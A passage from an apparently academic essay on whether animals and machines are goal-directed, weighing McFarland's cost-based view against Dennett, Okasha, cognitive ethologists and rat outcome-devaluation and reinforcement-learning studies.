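A second difficulty is that failed behavior may not show which goal an animal had. If a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out, its behavior is consistent with hunting either a mouse or a bird. The natural reply is that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared. But Tugby finds that the most obvious definitions based on what a system would do either face counterexamples or become empty. He then explores the idea that goal-directedness is a real disposition of certain systems, which can exist even if it never leads to success, as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking.

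McFarland avoids the equilibrium problem because he does not need to exclude the marble. When he calls it goal-seeking, he means that it tends toward a particular place and that no represented goal takes it there. The drawback is that he groups the marble with the missile, although only the missile adjusts its course.

### Okasha's three debates

Some of the disagreement arises because people are discussing different questions. Okasha distinguishes three contexts in which biologists attribute goals, and a salmon returning to the stream where it hatched can serve as an example in all three.

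The mid-twentieth-century debate was about what living processes in general have in common. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that the salmon's journey stops when it reaches an endpoint encoded in an evolved program. Nagel thought this criterion was too broad, since the knee reflex is programmed but hardly goal-directed, and he relied on plasticity and persistence instead. Both would have counted the salmon's journey as goal-directed. Researchers who study animal minds ask whether the salmon has a mental representation of the stream, and by their standard an insect flying toward a light is a typical example of behavior that is not goal-directed. Evolutionary biologists may say that the salmon's goal is to reproduce, meaning that its behavior evolved for that purpose. They also say that worker honeybees eat each other's eggs because they want the queen's offspring to survive, without supposing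 that bees have desires.

McFarland's strict definition belongs to the study of animal minds and his real cost function to evolutionary biology. A salmon's persistence in swimming upstream therefore doesn't count against his view, since he can agree that the salmon is goal-seeking and still ask what it represents.

Okasha adds that the evolutionary way of speaking works only when an animal's traits serve a single overall goal. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. This helps the fluke, which needs to get inside a sheep. An ethologist who inferred a goal function from the ant's behavior would get one that served the ant for most of the day and the parasite in the evening.

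In the oldest of the three debates, Okasha sides with those who look inside the system. A tadpole becoming a frog, a salamander regrowing a limb and a salmon finding its stream work in different ways, and may have in common only that they remind us of someone pursuing an aim. He concludes that goal-directedness is an objective property only if such processes share something in their mechanisms, and that the best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. Okasha thus agrees with McFarland that we should look at the mechanism, although his notion of representation is looser than McFarland's. He leaves open whether a tadpole's genes might represent the adult frog. DNA physically carries information, and the cell's machinery uses it to make proteins, but it is doubtful that any part of the tadpole uses it as a description of a frog.

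### Looking for the goal inside

The strict definition is useful in practice because an experimenter knows what to change. If the digital thermostat is goal-directed, changing only the number in its memory, from 20 to 23, should make the room warmer. If the room stays at 20, that number was not guiding the heating. To move the marble's resting place, by contrast, the experimenter would have to tilt or reshape the bowl. The thermostat with a dial passes this test, which is a good reason to class it as goal-directed despite the doubts about its contact. Tests of implicit goal-directedness, in which the experimenter disturbs the system and watches it recover, can't distinguish the two thermostats.

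A goal with its own bearer can also be combined with other goals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), which treats goals as mental representations, gives the example of someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and wants to avoid injury, and who can combine these into the single goal of running it without getting injured. A pill-bug cannot do this because it has no separate goal to combine.

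Researchers can't rewrite a rat's goal the way an engineer rewrites a memory cell, so they have to use indirect methods such as outcome devaluation. Nagel thought Mayr's view faced a serious objection because we can't observe the program inside an organism. Okasha replies that what makes a process goal-directed is a separate question from how we find out that it is. That is a fair defense of definitions like McFarland's, but it doesn't solve the practical problem of finding out, and Okasha doubts that anyone will produce fully explicit behavioral criteria for represented goals.

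Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, whether researchers infer goals from behavior or look for them in a system's internal states. This is hard to accept for the digital thermostat, where an engineer can point to the memory cell that stores the set temperature and the circuit that reads it. It is much more plausible for a brain, because information about a goal may be spread over thousands of nerve cells that also do other things. A researcher then has to decide which pattern of activity counts as carrying the goal and which cells count as using it.

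If no such pattern exists, the strict definition excludes the behavior, however skillful it is. It may also exclude much of what people do. Someone who runs to catch a ball can truthfully say that she is trying to catch it, so she represents that goal. But the dozens of small corrections her hand makes on the way may depend only on a procedure like the pill-bug's.

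## The argument that few systems are goal-directed

On McFarland's strict definition, a robot that stores its charger's coordinates and steers by them is goal-directed. Engineers can easily build such a robot, so the definition alone does not make goal-directed systems rare. McFarland also needed reasons to think that most animals and well-designed machines work some other way. The relevant texts are "The Teleological Imperative", one of his chapters in the 1989 debate volume, "Animals as cost-based robots" (1992), and the chapter on goals in his 1993 book with Bösser. The argument can be reconstructed with five premises:

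1. A system is goal-directed only if an explicit representation of the state to be achieved guides its behavior.
2. A system held to a goal until it gets there cannot keep weighing its other needs.
3. Natural selection favors animals that keep weighing their needs, and the market favors robots that do.
4. A system can behave in a purposeful-looking way without representing a goal.
5. People see purposes by habit.

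If having a goal makes a system inflexible, and selection removes inflexible systems, then few surviving systems should be goal-directed. An opponent will object that animals look as if they have goals. McFarland can answer that they would look that way even without goals, because simple mechanisms can produce such behavior and people are quick to see purposes in it.

### Dennett's intentional stance

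The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought a system could have a goal without explicitly representing it. We can predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or from the design of its program. We can also assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and then work out which move would be sensible. Dennett called this last approach the intentional stance. The computer scientist John McCarthy's notes *Dennett's "The intentional stance"* (1988) quote the central claim that being a "true believer" is nothing more than being a system whose behavior this strategy reliably predicts. By that standard, the thirsty bird has the goal of drinking if we can reliably predict its behavior by assuming that it does.

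Dennett (1983), in *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology*, recommended the intentional stance to people who study animals. He thought they needed a way to describe behavior without accepting behaviorism's restrictions or committing too early to one model of how animals process information. His example is the vervet monkey, whose calls appear to communicate. A monkey that calls at the sight of a leopard only out of alarm should call whether or not others are nearby, but one that wants to warn them should call less when it is alone. Attributing a goal to the monkey thus suggests an experiment, which is much of what Dennett wanted from the stance.

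McFarland's "Intentions as goads" was one of the commentaries on the article, and Dennett answered the commentators in "Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously". The two still disagreed when *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* came out. Writing about that book, Dennett adopted McFarland's labels for their positions. A realist, such as McFarland, credits an animal with a belief only if one could in principle identify the belief apart from its role in the system. A functionalist, such as Dennett, also credits it with beliefs that are only implicit in how the system works. Dennett admired the book's comparisons between animals and robots, and he agreed that we can treat natural selection as a designer. But he thought McFarland's criteria were demanding. Under them, it isn't clear that finding the way home counts as cognition unless the traveler uses a map, on paper or in the head.

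Dennett's own standard can look too low, since we can also predict a thermostat by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, asked why we shouldn't always prefer a chemical explanation of behavior, which is more precise and rests on wider principles. Nobody now would answer that some human movements have no chemical explanation. We might answer that we often don't know the chemistry, but this would make talk of goals a stopgap. Or we might answer that we can describe things however we like, but then thermostats have wants too, which Bennett remarked makes some people's blood boil. He preferred to say that an explanation by thoughts and wants can reveal patterns that a chemical one would miss. For example, a bird that walks to a puddle, flies to a birdbath or pecks dew from a leaf uses its muscles differently each time, but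 it is getting water in all three cases.

This is a good reason to explain behavior at the level of the whole animal, but McFarland can accept it. Walking to the puddle, flying to the birdbath and pecking at the dew all reduce the same deficit, *w*, so a cost account also groups them together. *Does the study of feeding behaviour benefit from a teleonomic framework* defends the assumption that animals feed to achieve a goal, on the grounds that it allows quantitative predictions. It criticizes a rival account, based on self-organization, for describing what animals do only after they have done it. A cost function with independently measured deficits also allows predictions, so their success would not favor goals over costs.

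Dennett and McFarland are largely answering different questions, and neither usage is mistaken. The intentional stance works equally well for the digital thermostat with a stored target and the one with a table, whereas the strict definition separates them. In *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, Castelfranchi (2022) makes a distinction close to McFarland's, between mere functions of behavior, which the agent does not represent, and true goals, which regulate what it does. As Okasha points out, even if Dennett is right that no sharp line divides real goals from "as if" ones, there would still be clear cases of each.

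One can therefore reasonably define goal-directedness as requiring an explicit representation of the goal. But showing that few animals are goal-directed in this sense does not refute Dennett, who can still say that many of them have goals.

### Noble, Wilkes and Montefiore

Another objection is that McFarland was wrong to look for a physically identifiable bearer of a goal, like that of the number in the thermostat. In the 1989 volume edited by Montefiore and Noble, Denis Noble argued that intentions do not cause events in the nervous system, although intentionality is responsible for our actions. When a woman reaches for a glass of water, impulses in her nerves make her muscles contract, and earlier impulses produced those. A physiologist following this chain backward finds no gap that an intention would have to fill, but a complete list of the impulses would not include the fact that she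 was getting a drink.

Noble had been thinking about this since a 1967 exchange with the philosopher Charles Taylor, which he recounts in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2022). Taylor's defense of explanation by purpose seemed to allow two behaviors to differ when nothing in the body did. Noble, a physiologist, found that hard to accept. Taylor replied that his account didn't require this. Even if each behavior in a series has a matching neural event, the behaviors may form an obvious pattern while the neural events look disordered when we try to use them to explain the behavior. Noble responded that, if so, whether explanations by purpose are valid is a conceptual question that no experiment can settle.

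Kathy Wilkes usually sided with McFarland, but she agreed with Noble that an intention can't cause an action the way a nerve impulse causes a muscle to contract. She argued that "being a cause", "serving to explain" and "being responsible for" mean different things, and that whether an explanation is good depends on what puzzles the person asking. "She was thirsty" is a good answer to a friend who asks why a woman reached for a glass, but a neurologist who asks why her hand shook on the way needs a different one. Wilkes found it increasingly hard to think of any real case in which an explanation by intentions and another kind of explanation competed to explain exactly the same thing. She still asked whether a scientific theory might do without intentions, though she did not want to abandon every mental term, as the early behaviorists had.

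The zoologist J. Z. Young, who discovered the squid's giant nerve fiber, told Noble that Wilkes's chapters were clear and largely correct. He was less complimentary about Noble's and Montefiore's. Young's own work involved a similar contrast between levels of explanation. The fiber triggers the jet of water that a squid uses to escape predators, and Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley won a Nobel Prize for explaining how an impulse travels along it. Young reportedly compared this to giving a prize to the typewriter instead of the author. He thought the fiber existed because squid need to escape quickly, and that an account of the impulse alone left this out.

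If Wilkes was right that cost and goal explanations don't compete, McFarland's modest claim holds, since an ethologist can explain drinking by costs without mentioning goals. His radical claim would then be in doubt, because a complete explanation of the woman's movements that left out her goal would not show that she had none. A complete account of the ink on a page could likewise leave out what the words mean without showing that they are meaningless.

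McFarland can fairly reply that at least some goals have a physical bearer with physical effects. The number stored in a digital thermostat is a cause in the ordinary sense, because raising it makes the room warmer. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether a bird has a physical bearer for its goals. Shawn Lockery, another contributor to the volume, outlined how physiologists might study intentional behavior. Noble and Wilkes give us grounds to doubt that every intention we ascribe to a person corresponds to something separate in the brain, but they don't give us grounds to stop looking for intentions that do.

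Alan Montefiore based his defense of intentional concepts on language. A woman who shouts "The bridge is out!" at a passing driver is warning him. If we leave out what she intends, we can describe the noise she makes and the driver's braking, but not the warning, or the difference between understanding it and being startled by it. The argument also applies to McFarland, since he was trying to persuade his readers. But because it depends on language, it doesn't apply to the bird. Donald Davidson even argued that a creature without language can't have beliefs or desires, a view that Okasha says is unpopular with scientists who study animals.

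Noble has since gone beyond the 1989 debate to argue that in any living system the higher levels of organization constrain what the molecules do, so explanations at higher levels are indispensable. Even if he is right, we still have to work out which kind of higher-level explanation we need. The leaking tank has no goal, even though the depth of the water, a property of the whole tank, controls how fast the molecules leave.

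### Held to a goal until it is reached

McFarland's argument depends on the contrast between opportunity and goals, which he put in the title of a 1995 chapter, *Opportunity versus goals in robots, animals and people*. An animal with a fixed goal passes up opportunities. The resulting loss can be calculated for the bird with a hunger of 6 and a thirst of 5, when seeds and water are side by side and it can take in one unit of either per minute.

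Suppose the bird makes being full its goal and sticks to it. It eats for six minutes and then drinks for five. A second bird compares *hr* with *ws* continuously, as before. A third compares them only every two minutes and does whatever is more urgent until the next comparison. After eleven minutes, none of the three is hungry or thirsty. The table gives the cost *h*² + *w*² added up over that time, and the cost at the moment of an interruption after six minutes.

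| How the bird chooses | Total over 11 minutes | Cost after 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Compares continuously | 222 | 12.5 |
| Compares every two minutes | 223.7 | 13 |
| Eats until full, then drinks | 263.7 | 25 |

McFarland was right that sticking to a goal until the end raises the total cost. The stubborn bird's total is 19 percent higher than the lowest possible, and if it is interrupted at six minutes, it is twice as badly off. But the bird that compares every two minutes also ignores its other need for long stretches, and with only six comparisons its total is less than 1 percent above the minimum. Nearly all of the stubborn bird's extra cost therefore comes from not reconsidering until it is full.

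The strict definition requires a representation of the goal to guide the behavior, but that representation may share control with other things, and the system may abandon the goal halfway. The legged robot that follows a green sphere stores the sphere's position and weighs following it against staying upright. The premise is true of systems that can't abandon a goal, but not of every system that has one.

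McFarland could reply that if costs determine which goal a system adopts and when it gives up, then costs control its behavior and the goal is only the means by which they do so. That describes such a system fairly, but the system still has a goal, because the robot walks somewhere else when the user moves the sphere.

McCarthy's notes contain a good example of this division of labor. He complained that Dennett had confused a general desire for food with the much more specific desire needed to order in a restaurant. He added that once the customer has ordered, she has a new desire, for the kitchen to carry out the order. Her hunger, the prices and the time she has may all affect her choice of soup, but after she orders, the goal of getting soup guides what she does. She will send back a plate of fish, even though it would fill her just as well, but she will abandon the soup at once if the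 fire alarm goes off.

### Why commitment can pay

McFarland imagined robots sold in a market where nobody would buy a machine that didn't earn back its cost. Animals have to be just as efficient. This supports the idea that selection favors choosing by cost, but choosing also takes time that could be spent on other tasks. A household robot can't find out how many plates are dirty without going into the kitchen, and it isn't cleaning the floor while it looks.

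Suppose that a robot has *n* = 40 activities to choose from and that checking each one costs *c* = 0.01 units. About once every 20 minutes something better than its present activity turns up, so the rate λ is 0.05 a minute, and the robot loses *g* = 4 units a minute until it notices. If it reviews all its options every *k* minutes, the reviews cost *nc*/*k* a minute. A new opportunity waits *k*/2 minutes on average before the robot notices it, which adds λ*gk*/2 a minute. The sum is smallest when

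*k* = √(2*nc*/λ*g*),

which here is two minutes. The robot then pays 0.4 units a minute in total. If it reviewed its options every six seconds, it would pay about 4, and if it did so every 20 minutes, about 2. With four times as many activities to check, the best interval would be twice as long.

Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025), in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, similarly expect people to be most committed when there are many alternatives or when learning about them takes a lot of time or effort. They define goals as mental representations of desired future outcomes that guide sustained behavior, a definition close to McFarland's. They argue that human stubbornness about goals, which psychologists often treat as a bias, can make sense for a creature with limited time and attention.

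In one experiment they describe, adults and children chose between two goals to pursue later. Some learned what each goal would cost before choosing, and others afterward. Those who had already chosen tended to stick with their choice once they knew the costs. They had not yet put any effort into either goal, so they can't have been trying to avoid wasting an investment, which is the usual "sunk cost" explanation.

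In another experiment, participants moved step by step toward a chosen goal while its value and the values of the alternatives changed independently, so switching was sometimes better. As they progressed, they paid less attention to information about the alternatives but still reacted when their own goal lost value. The more committed participants were also worse at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives.

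People are more likely to give up their current goal when it loses value than when an alternative gains as much. An agent that simply weighed its options would treat the two changes alike. If the goal is worth 8 and the alternative 5, the alternative ends up ahead by 1 whether the goal loses 4 or the alternative gains 4. Holton and colleagues suggest that people keep checking the current goal against a threshold, such as a long-run average or an expected rate of progress, instead of comparing it with everything else. Each check takes one comparison, whereas the household robot needs 40.

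Commitment can also help people keep to a good decision when a temptation is near. People often prefer a large, late reward to a small, early one until the small one is close at hand. Suppose that someone divides the value of a meal by one plus the number of hours until she gets it. A home-cooked lasagna at eight o'clock is worth 10 to her and a take-out at six is worth 5. At noon the lasagna scores 1.1 and the take-out 0.7, so she plans to cook. By five they are level, and at six, as she passes the take-out shop, the take-out scores 5 and the lasagna only 3.3. She will buy the take-out if she is still weighing her options, but she may hardly notice the shop if she settled on cooking at noon and stopped considering alternatives. There is some evidence that goals have this effect. In one study, people who had been reminded of the goal of studying were slower to recognize a word for a temptation,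 such as "basketball".

McFarland could object that the fault lies in how she values delayed meals, and that an animal with a well-adjusted goal function would not need protection. But selection acts on the animals that exist, and if their valuations fluctuate, a tendency to stick to earlier decisions may be useful.

Commitment alone doesn't show that a system represents a goal. The bird that kept eating until drinking was better by a clear margin was committed, and so were the simulated animals in which hunger and thirst suppressed each other. Holton and colleagues' lasagna cook shows more than commitment when she finds no pasta sheets at her usual shop and drives to another one across town. A margin in favor of her present activity can't explain this, because driving across town is a new activity, which she takes up only as a way to get lasagna. One study they cite found a similar division,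 in which people tended to choose goals by habit, relying on what had been rewarding before, and then planned flexibly how to reach them.

In the laboratory, participants usually earned less by staying committed than they could have, and Holton and colleagues infer the benefits of commitment from the demands of ordinary life without measuring them over a lifetime. It is not yet known whether people adjust their commitment to circumstances, or how far other species share it. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against McFarland's 1989 claim that even human behavior isn't goal-directed than against the claim that goals are rare among animals.

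The products people buy do not clearly support McFarland either. Drivers buy navigation devices that store a destination and work out a new route after a wrong turn, and householders buy thermostats that store a set temperature. Both devices are goal-directed in the strict sense. McFarland could say that each has only one job and that its owner weighs competing needs, as when a driver decides to turn back because the children are tired. He was concerned with machines that must manage several needs by themselves, and those do have to respond to changing costs. But a household robot could respond by adopting the charger as its goal when its battery runs low and dropping that goal if a fire breaks out.

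Because deciding itself uses resources, selection and the market can favor systems that are sensitive to costs without favoring systems that weigh everything all the time. This part of the argument therefore gives no reason to expect represented goals to be rare.

### Purposeful behavior without goals

McFarland's claim that a system can seem purposeful without representing a goal is better supported. *Portia* reaches its prey by following horizontal lines, and a pill-bug finds a light by balancing the stimulation of its two eyes. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agrees that "a startling amount of intelligent activity" needs no reasoning. A creature whose senses respond to the right properties of its surroundings can cope with quite complicated environments without concepts.

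But Kirsh was arguing against Brooks, and he thought there was a limit to what such a creature could do. Imagine that the lasagna cook has only a set of fixed rules. One rule might send her to the second shop when the first has no pasta sheets, and another to a neighbor when both shops are closed. Her behavior would look the same as before in every situation the rules covered. But each new obstacle would need another rule, and someone would have to foresee it. If she stores the goal and knows something about shops and neighbors, she can work out what to do when the road floods.

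The example of the fixed rules shows that purposeful behavior can occur without a goal, but not how often it does. *Portia* looked like a planner and turned out to follow a rule, but another animal might seem to follow a rule and turn out to plan. In rats, the usual test of whether behavior is goal-directed is outcome devaluation.

Evolution is also a reason not to generalize from spiders to every other animal. Okasha argues that if inner representations cause much of what people do, we should be ready to find the same in some other animals, because they share an evolutionary history and much of their neurophysiology with us. McFarland could avoid this conclusion only by denying representations to people as well, which he was apparently willing to do in 1989.

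### The habit of seeing purposes

McFarland used the term "teleological imperative" for our tendency to attribute intentions and purposes to other people and animals. According to Fell (1999), J. S. Kennedy took up McFarland's warning about this tendency in 1992. Kennedy objected to treating cognition as a cause of animal behavior, a practice he called "resurgent anthropomorphism". He denied that cognitive science's more sophisticated models of information processing made it more acceptable.

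Psychologists have good evidence that people are strongly inclined, from early in life, to interpret what others do as directed at goals (*'Obsessed with goals'*, 2007). An observer who infers that someone wants a jar open can predict where that person's hand will go next and learn how to open a jar. But many goals would fit the same movement, so the observer has to make further assumptions, just as a researcher does when inferring an animal's costs from its behavior.

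The habit extends well beyond other people. Varella (2018), in *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology*, describes anthropomorphism as a bias toward false positives. He distinguishes reasoning about physical causes from reasoning about design, basic goals and beliefs, and holds that the last three can lead us to see human traits where there are none. This bias could have been useful, because mistaking wind in the grass for a stalking lion wastes only a little time, while mistaking a lion for the wind can be fatal.

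The origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true, and the tendency to see goals may have spread because it is often right. Still, a bias toward false positives makes our impressions weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 systems in 1,000 are goal-directed, and that an observer sees a purpose in 95 percent of those and in 60 percent of the others. She will see a purpose in 95 goal-directed systems and in 540 that are not, so the chance that a system is goal-directed rises from 10 percent to only 15 percent when it looks purposeful to her. McFarland's warning therefore holds for casual impressions, but a well-controlled experiment can distinguish goal-directed systems from those that only look purposeful.

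McFarland is right that looking purposeful is weak evidence of a represented goal, but the calculation assumes that goal-directed systems are rare, which the argument was supposed to establish. The argument could establish this only if having a goal made a system too inflexible to survive.

According to Okasha, McFarland went further in 1989 and called our belief that people's actions are goal-directed a delusion that natural selection had programmed into us. He seems to have thought this because he did not believe in mental representation at all, as he saw no way to reconcile everyday talk of beliefs and desires with neuroscience. Okasha compares this to Paul Churchland's eliminative materialism, the view that a mature neuroscience will not contain beliefs and desires.

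The claim is hard to state consistently. A delusion is a false belief, and someone who believes that she acts for goals represents herself as doing so, so if nobody represents anything, nobody can be deluded. An eliminative materialist would answer that "delusion" is only a convenient word, and that neuroscience will one day describe in other terms whatever makes people say that they have goals. In his later work, however, McFarland defined representation instead of rejecting it, and a shopper with a list easily meets even the strict standard he set in 2008.

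## Replies from the study of animal minds

Animals cannot tell us what they are trying to do, so anyone who thinks they act on beliefs and desires needs other evidence. Cognitive ethologists looked for it in animals' everyday lives, and argued that explaining behavior by beliefs and desires leads to experiments that could refute those explanations. Experimental psychologists doubted that natural behavior could settle the matter, and devised a laboratory test of whether an animal's action depends on what it expects to get. Rats pass or fail this test depending on how they were trained.

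### The case for cognitive ethology

The zoologist Donald Griffin introduced the term "cognitive ethology" in *The Question of Animal Awareness* (1976). Ristau writes in *Cognitive Ethology* that he meant the study of animals' mental lives, particularly as they solve everyday problems in their natural world. She thinks wild animals may be solving harder problems than experimenters usually set them. She adds that laboratory work can guide field research, since attempts to teach language to apes suggested abilities to look for in the wild.

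In *On Aims and Methods of Cognitive Ethology*, Jamieson and Bekoff recall that Niko Tinbergen divided ethology into four problems in 1963: the causes of a behavior, its survival value, its evolution and its development in the individual. McFarland's real cost function concerns survival value, while the claim that an animal acts on a belief concerns causes, so an ethologist could accept both. McFarland objected to the claim about causes partly because he thought nobody had made it testable.

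McFarland wrote in *Problems of Animal Behaviour* (1989) that a scientist's hunch has to lead to a theory that evidence could overturn, and that students of animal cognition had not produced one. In *Cognitive Ethology* (1997), the biologist Marc Bekoff and the philosopher Colin Allen therefore list him among the field's "slayers", who deny that it could ever succeed. They reply that his chapter on cognition refers to very little recent work, although he had called another slayer's treatment of the subject poor. McFarland also wondered whether we have evolved to assume that deceitful acts are intentional. Bekoff and Allen answer that this is an empirical question that needs detailed study.

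These replies defend a field of research against someone who had dismissed it. They do not weaken his argument about costs, because even if all hypotheses about animal beliefs were testable, most of them could still be false.

Ristau's work on piping plovers shows what the ethologists had in mind. When a predator approaches its young, a plover may pretend to have an injured wing and lead the predator away. Okasha reports that the display varies closely with the predator's position and movement, and that Ristau explains it by saying that the plover wants to lead the predator away. She has said that this way of thinking led her to experiments nobody had done before. Field workers can also run controlled experiments by playing recorded calls to wild animals. Bekoff and Allen are right that a field with such methods is more than a collection of anecdotes. But a false hypothesis can also suggest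 good experiments. A plover that followed a few rules, such as moving away from the nest while staying in the predator's view, might behave in much the same way.

Critics often prefer rule-based explanations because they seem simpler. Bekoff and Allen object that nobody has an explicit standard for ranking psychological processes by complexity, so the preference rests on intuition. Their objection is reasonable, since a long list of rules may be more complex than one desire and a few beliefs. Looking for a situation in which the rules and the desire predict different behavior is more useful than comparing their simplicity.

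In his dissertation, *Attributing Intentional States to Animals* (1989), Allen argued that cognitive ethologists should be realists about beliefs rather than treat them as a helpful way of talking, which puts him closer to McFarland than to Dennett. But Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, also argued against settling on a definition before doing the research. Chemists picked out gold by its color, hardness and density before they understood atoms, and comparing many samples led them to a better account of what gold is. McFarland instead fixed a strict definition first and then asked which animals met it. This makes it clearer what evidence would count, but a definition that comes too early can exclude the wrong things, just as defining carbon by the properties of graphite would have excluded diamond.

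Allen also answers the charge that explanations by belief are circular. If Joe's umbrella is our only evidence that he expects rain, we can't use that expectation to explain why he has it. But he may also have warned his friends and put his houseplants out in the yard, which would be independent evidence. Ethologists need such evidence about animals, just as a cost model needs a measure of hunger that doesn't come from the choices it explains. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, adds that nobody can interpret a single episode, so researchers have to study how an animal responds to a whole class of situations.

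Allen suggests asking whether an animal can tell when its own information is misleading. A simple thermostat can't, because if someone bends its metal coil by hand, it responds as though the room had changed temperature. Vervet monkeys may be able to tell, though Allen calls the evidence anecdotal. In an experiment he describes, subordinate males were less aggressive toward an infant when they could see its mother behind clear glass than when sheet metal or a one-way mirror hid her. The mother could see through the mirror, and her later aggression toward the males depended on what she had seen. After a few such experiences, males spent more time inspecting the mirror than interacting with the infant. They may have suspected that someone was watching, or simply learned that aggression tended to follow when the mirror was present.

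### A belief about what an action does

The experimental psychologist Cecilia Heyes, whom Bekoff and Allen also count among the slayers, wanted stricter evidence. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson 1995) defends a proposal that she and Anthony Dickinson made in 1990. They hold that explaining an animal's action by belief and desire is warranted only if experiments show that the action depends on both a belief that it will cause a certain result and a desire for that result. An experimenter can test for the belief by changing what the action causes, and for the desire by changing how much the animal wants the result.

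Heyes and Dickinson thought such tests necessary because we attribute beliefs and desires so freely. We are tempted to say that a sunflower wants to face the sun, or that a mimosa folds its leaves because it dislikes being touched. They argued that to credibly treat animals' beliefs as real states, one must specify when an explanation by belief would be unacceptable. McFarland made a similar complaint, but Heyes and Dickinson went on to specify those conditions.

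Some behavior that looks purposeful fails the test of belief. A pigeon that has learned that a small light signals food will approach the light and peck it. The experimenter can then introduce an omission schedule, in which any peck at the light cancels the food. A pigeon that understood this would stop pecking and eat. Heyes and Dickinson describe one whose pecking instead went through two full cycles of dying away and returning over 40 trials. While the bird pecked, no food arrived, so the light no longer signaled food and lost its attraction. Once the bird stopped, food followed the light again and the pecking resumed.

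Allen and Bekoff suggested in a 1995 critique that animals on these schedules may still believe that their action produces food, because they get food often enough to sustain the belief. In one experiment, chicks that approached a food bowl got food about 30 percent of the time. Heyes and Dickinson reply that this explanation does not fit the timing of the pigeon's pecking, which returns after trials on which the bird held back and got food. Those trials should have taught it to keep holding back.

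### Making a reward less wanted

A rat that presses a lever for food is a better candidate for explicit goal representation. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then repeatedly let some of the rats eat pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. These rats came to eat fewer pellets than a comparison group that had eaten pellets and been made ill at separate times. When all the rats could press the lever again, but received no pellets, those that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less.

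The final test had to omit the pellets. If pressing had still produced them, a rat with no memory of what the lever delivered could have pressed, eaten a pellet it now disliked, and pressed less as a result. Without pellets, the rat could not learn during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant. It had to combine two things it had learned at different times, that pressing produced these pellets and that the pellets had become unpleasant.

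Another way to make a reward less wanted is to let the animal have its fill. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, a 2026 study, tested mice that had learned to press a lever for one flavor of Ensure, a nutritional drink. Before one test, each mouse had 45 minutes to drink the flavor it had worked for. Before another, it drank a different flavor. The order of the two tests varied across the mice. After limited training, the mice pressed less when they had just filled up on the flavor they had worked for. General fullness can't explain the difference, because the mice drank equal amounts before each test.

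A devaluation test alone does not establish the belief that Heyes and Dickinson required. If an experimenter made the pigeon's food unpleasant, the bird might peck the light less because the light now signaled something unpleasant, even if the bird had no idea what its pecking does. Dickinson therefore keeps a separate criterion, which Okasha explains with another experiment. Food that used to follow one action starts to follow a different one, and the animal must be able to learn this change. Dickinson argues that rats meet both criteria.

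### Stored values and computed values

Researchers in reinforcement learning explain the devaluation test by contrasting two ways of evaluating an action. A model-free system stores a value for the action itself and revises it only when the action has consequences. A model-based system stores what the action leads to and works out the action's value from how good that outcome is now.

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* represents the experiment as a task in which pressing a lever and then entering the food magazine earns a reward of 1. After devaluation, the same food is worth −1. To simplify, suppose that every press during training produces a pellet, and that a model-free rat adjusts its stored value *Q* after each press by

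*Q* ← *Q* + 0.2(*R* − *Q*),

where *R* is the reward it has just received. By the end of training, *Q* is very close to 1. The experimenter then makes the rat ill after eating pellets in a cage without a lever. The rat now dislikes pellets, but *Q* is still 1 because the rat has not pressed since. A model-based rat remembers that pressing produces a pellet. It calculates the value of pressing as the probability of a pellet times its present worth, which is 1 × 1 = 1 before the illness and 1 × (−1) = −1 afterward.

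| Stage | Model-free value of pressing | Model-based value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | 1 | 1 |
| After the illness, before any press | 1 | −1 |
| After three presses without a pellet | 0.51 | has not pressed |
| After three presses with a pellet instead | 0.02 | has not pressed |

If grooming is worth 0.1 to both rats, the model-based rat grooms from the start of the test, while the model-free rat presses. The model-free rat's stored value falls as its presses go unrewarded, but it would fall just as fast in a rat that still liked the pellets, so the experimenter has to compare rats that no longer like the pellets with rats that still do. If presses earn pellets again, each pellet moves the stored value toward −1, and after three of them the model-free rat prefers grooming too.

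Some real rats behave much like the model-free one. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* describes rats exposed to amphetamine before training. In a test without food, they kept pressing even though illness had put them off the pellets. Some had also received eticlopride, a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor, and others had received saline instead. When pellets returned, the saline group pressed less, but the eticlopride group pressed about as much as rats that still liked the pellets.

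The rats in both of these groups kept pressing the lever in the test without food, but they entered the food magazine less often. They had learned that the pellets were bad, and this affected one of their responses but not the other. The drop in magazine entries could be explained by a computed value, or by a stored value if the rats had collected unpleasant pellets from a magazine during the illness training. In either case, whether a rat is goal-directed is too broad a question, because the experiments classify particular responses, while McFarland's definition applies to whole systems.

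### When an action becomes a habit

Psychologists call a response a habit if it no longer depends on the current value of its outcome. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams in which rats pressed a lever less after the outcome was devalued, unless he had trained them far beyond first mastering the task. Those rats pressed as much as before. The usual explanation is that the sight of the lever, or the box as a whole, has come to trigger pressing directly.

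Dickinson argued in 1985 that a rat forms a habit when it no longer experiences a connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets, and that the amount of training does not matter in itself. Suppose a pellet becomes available an average of 30 seconds after the last one, and the rat collects it with its next press. If the rat presses at random moments, averaging 30 presses a minute, the next press comes about 2 seconds later and the rat gets a pellet every 32 seconds. If it presses twice as often, it gets a pellet every 31 seconds, which is only 3 percent more food. If every sixteenth press earned a pellet instead, pressing twice as often would double the food. Rats do form habits faster on the first kind of schedule, which psychologists call an interval schedule.

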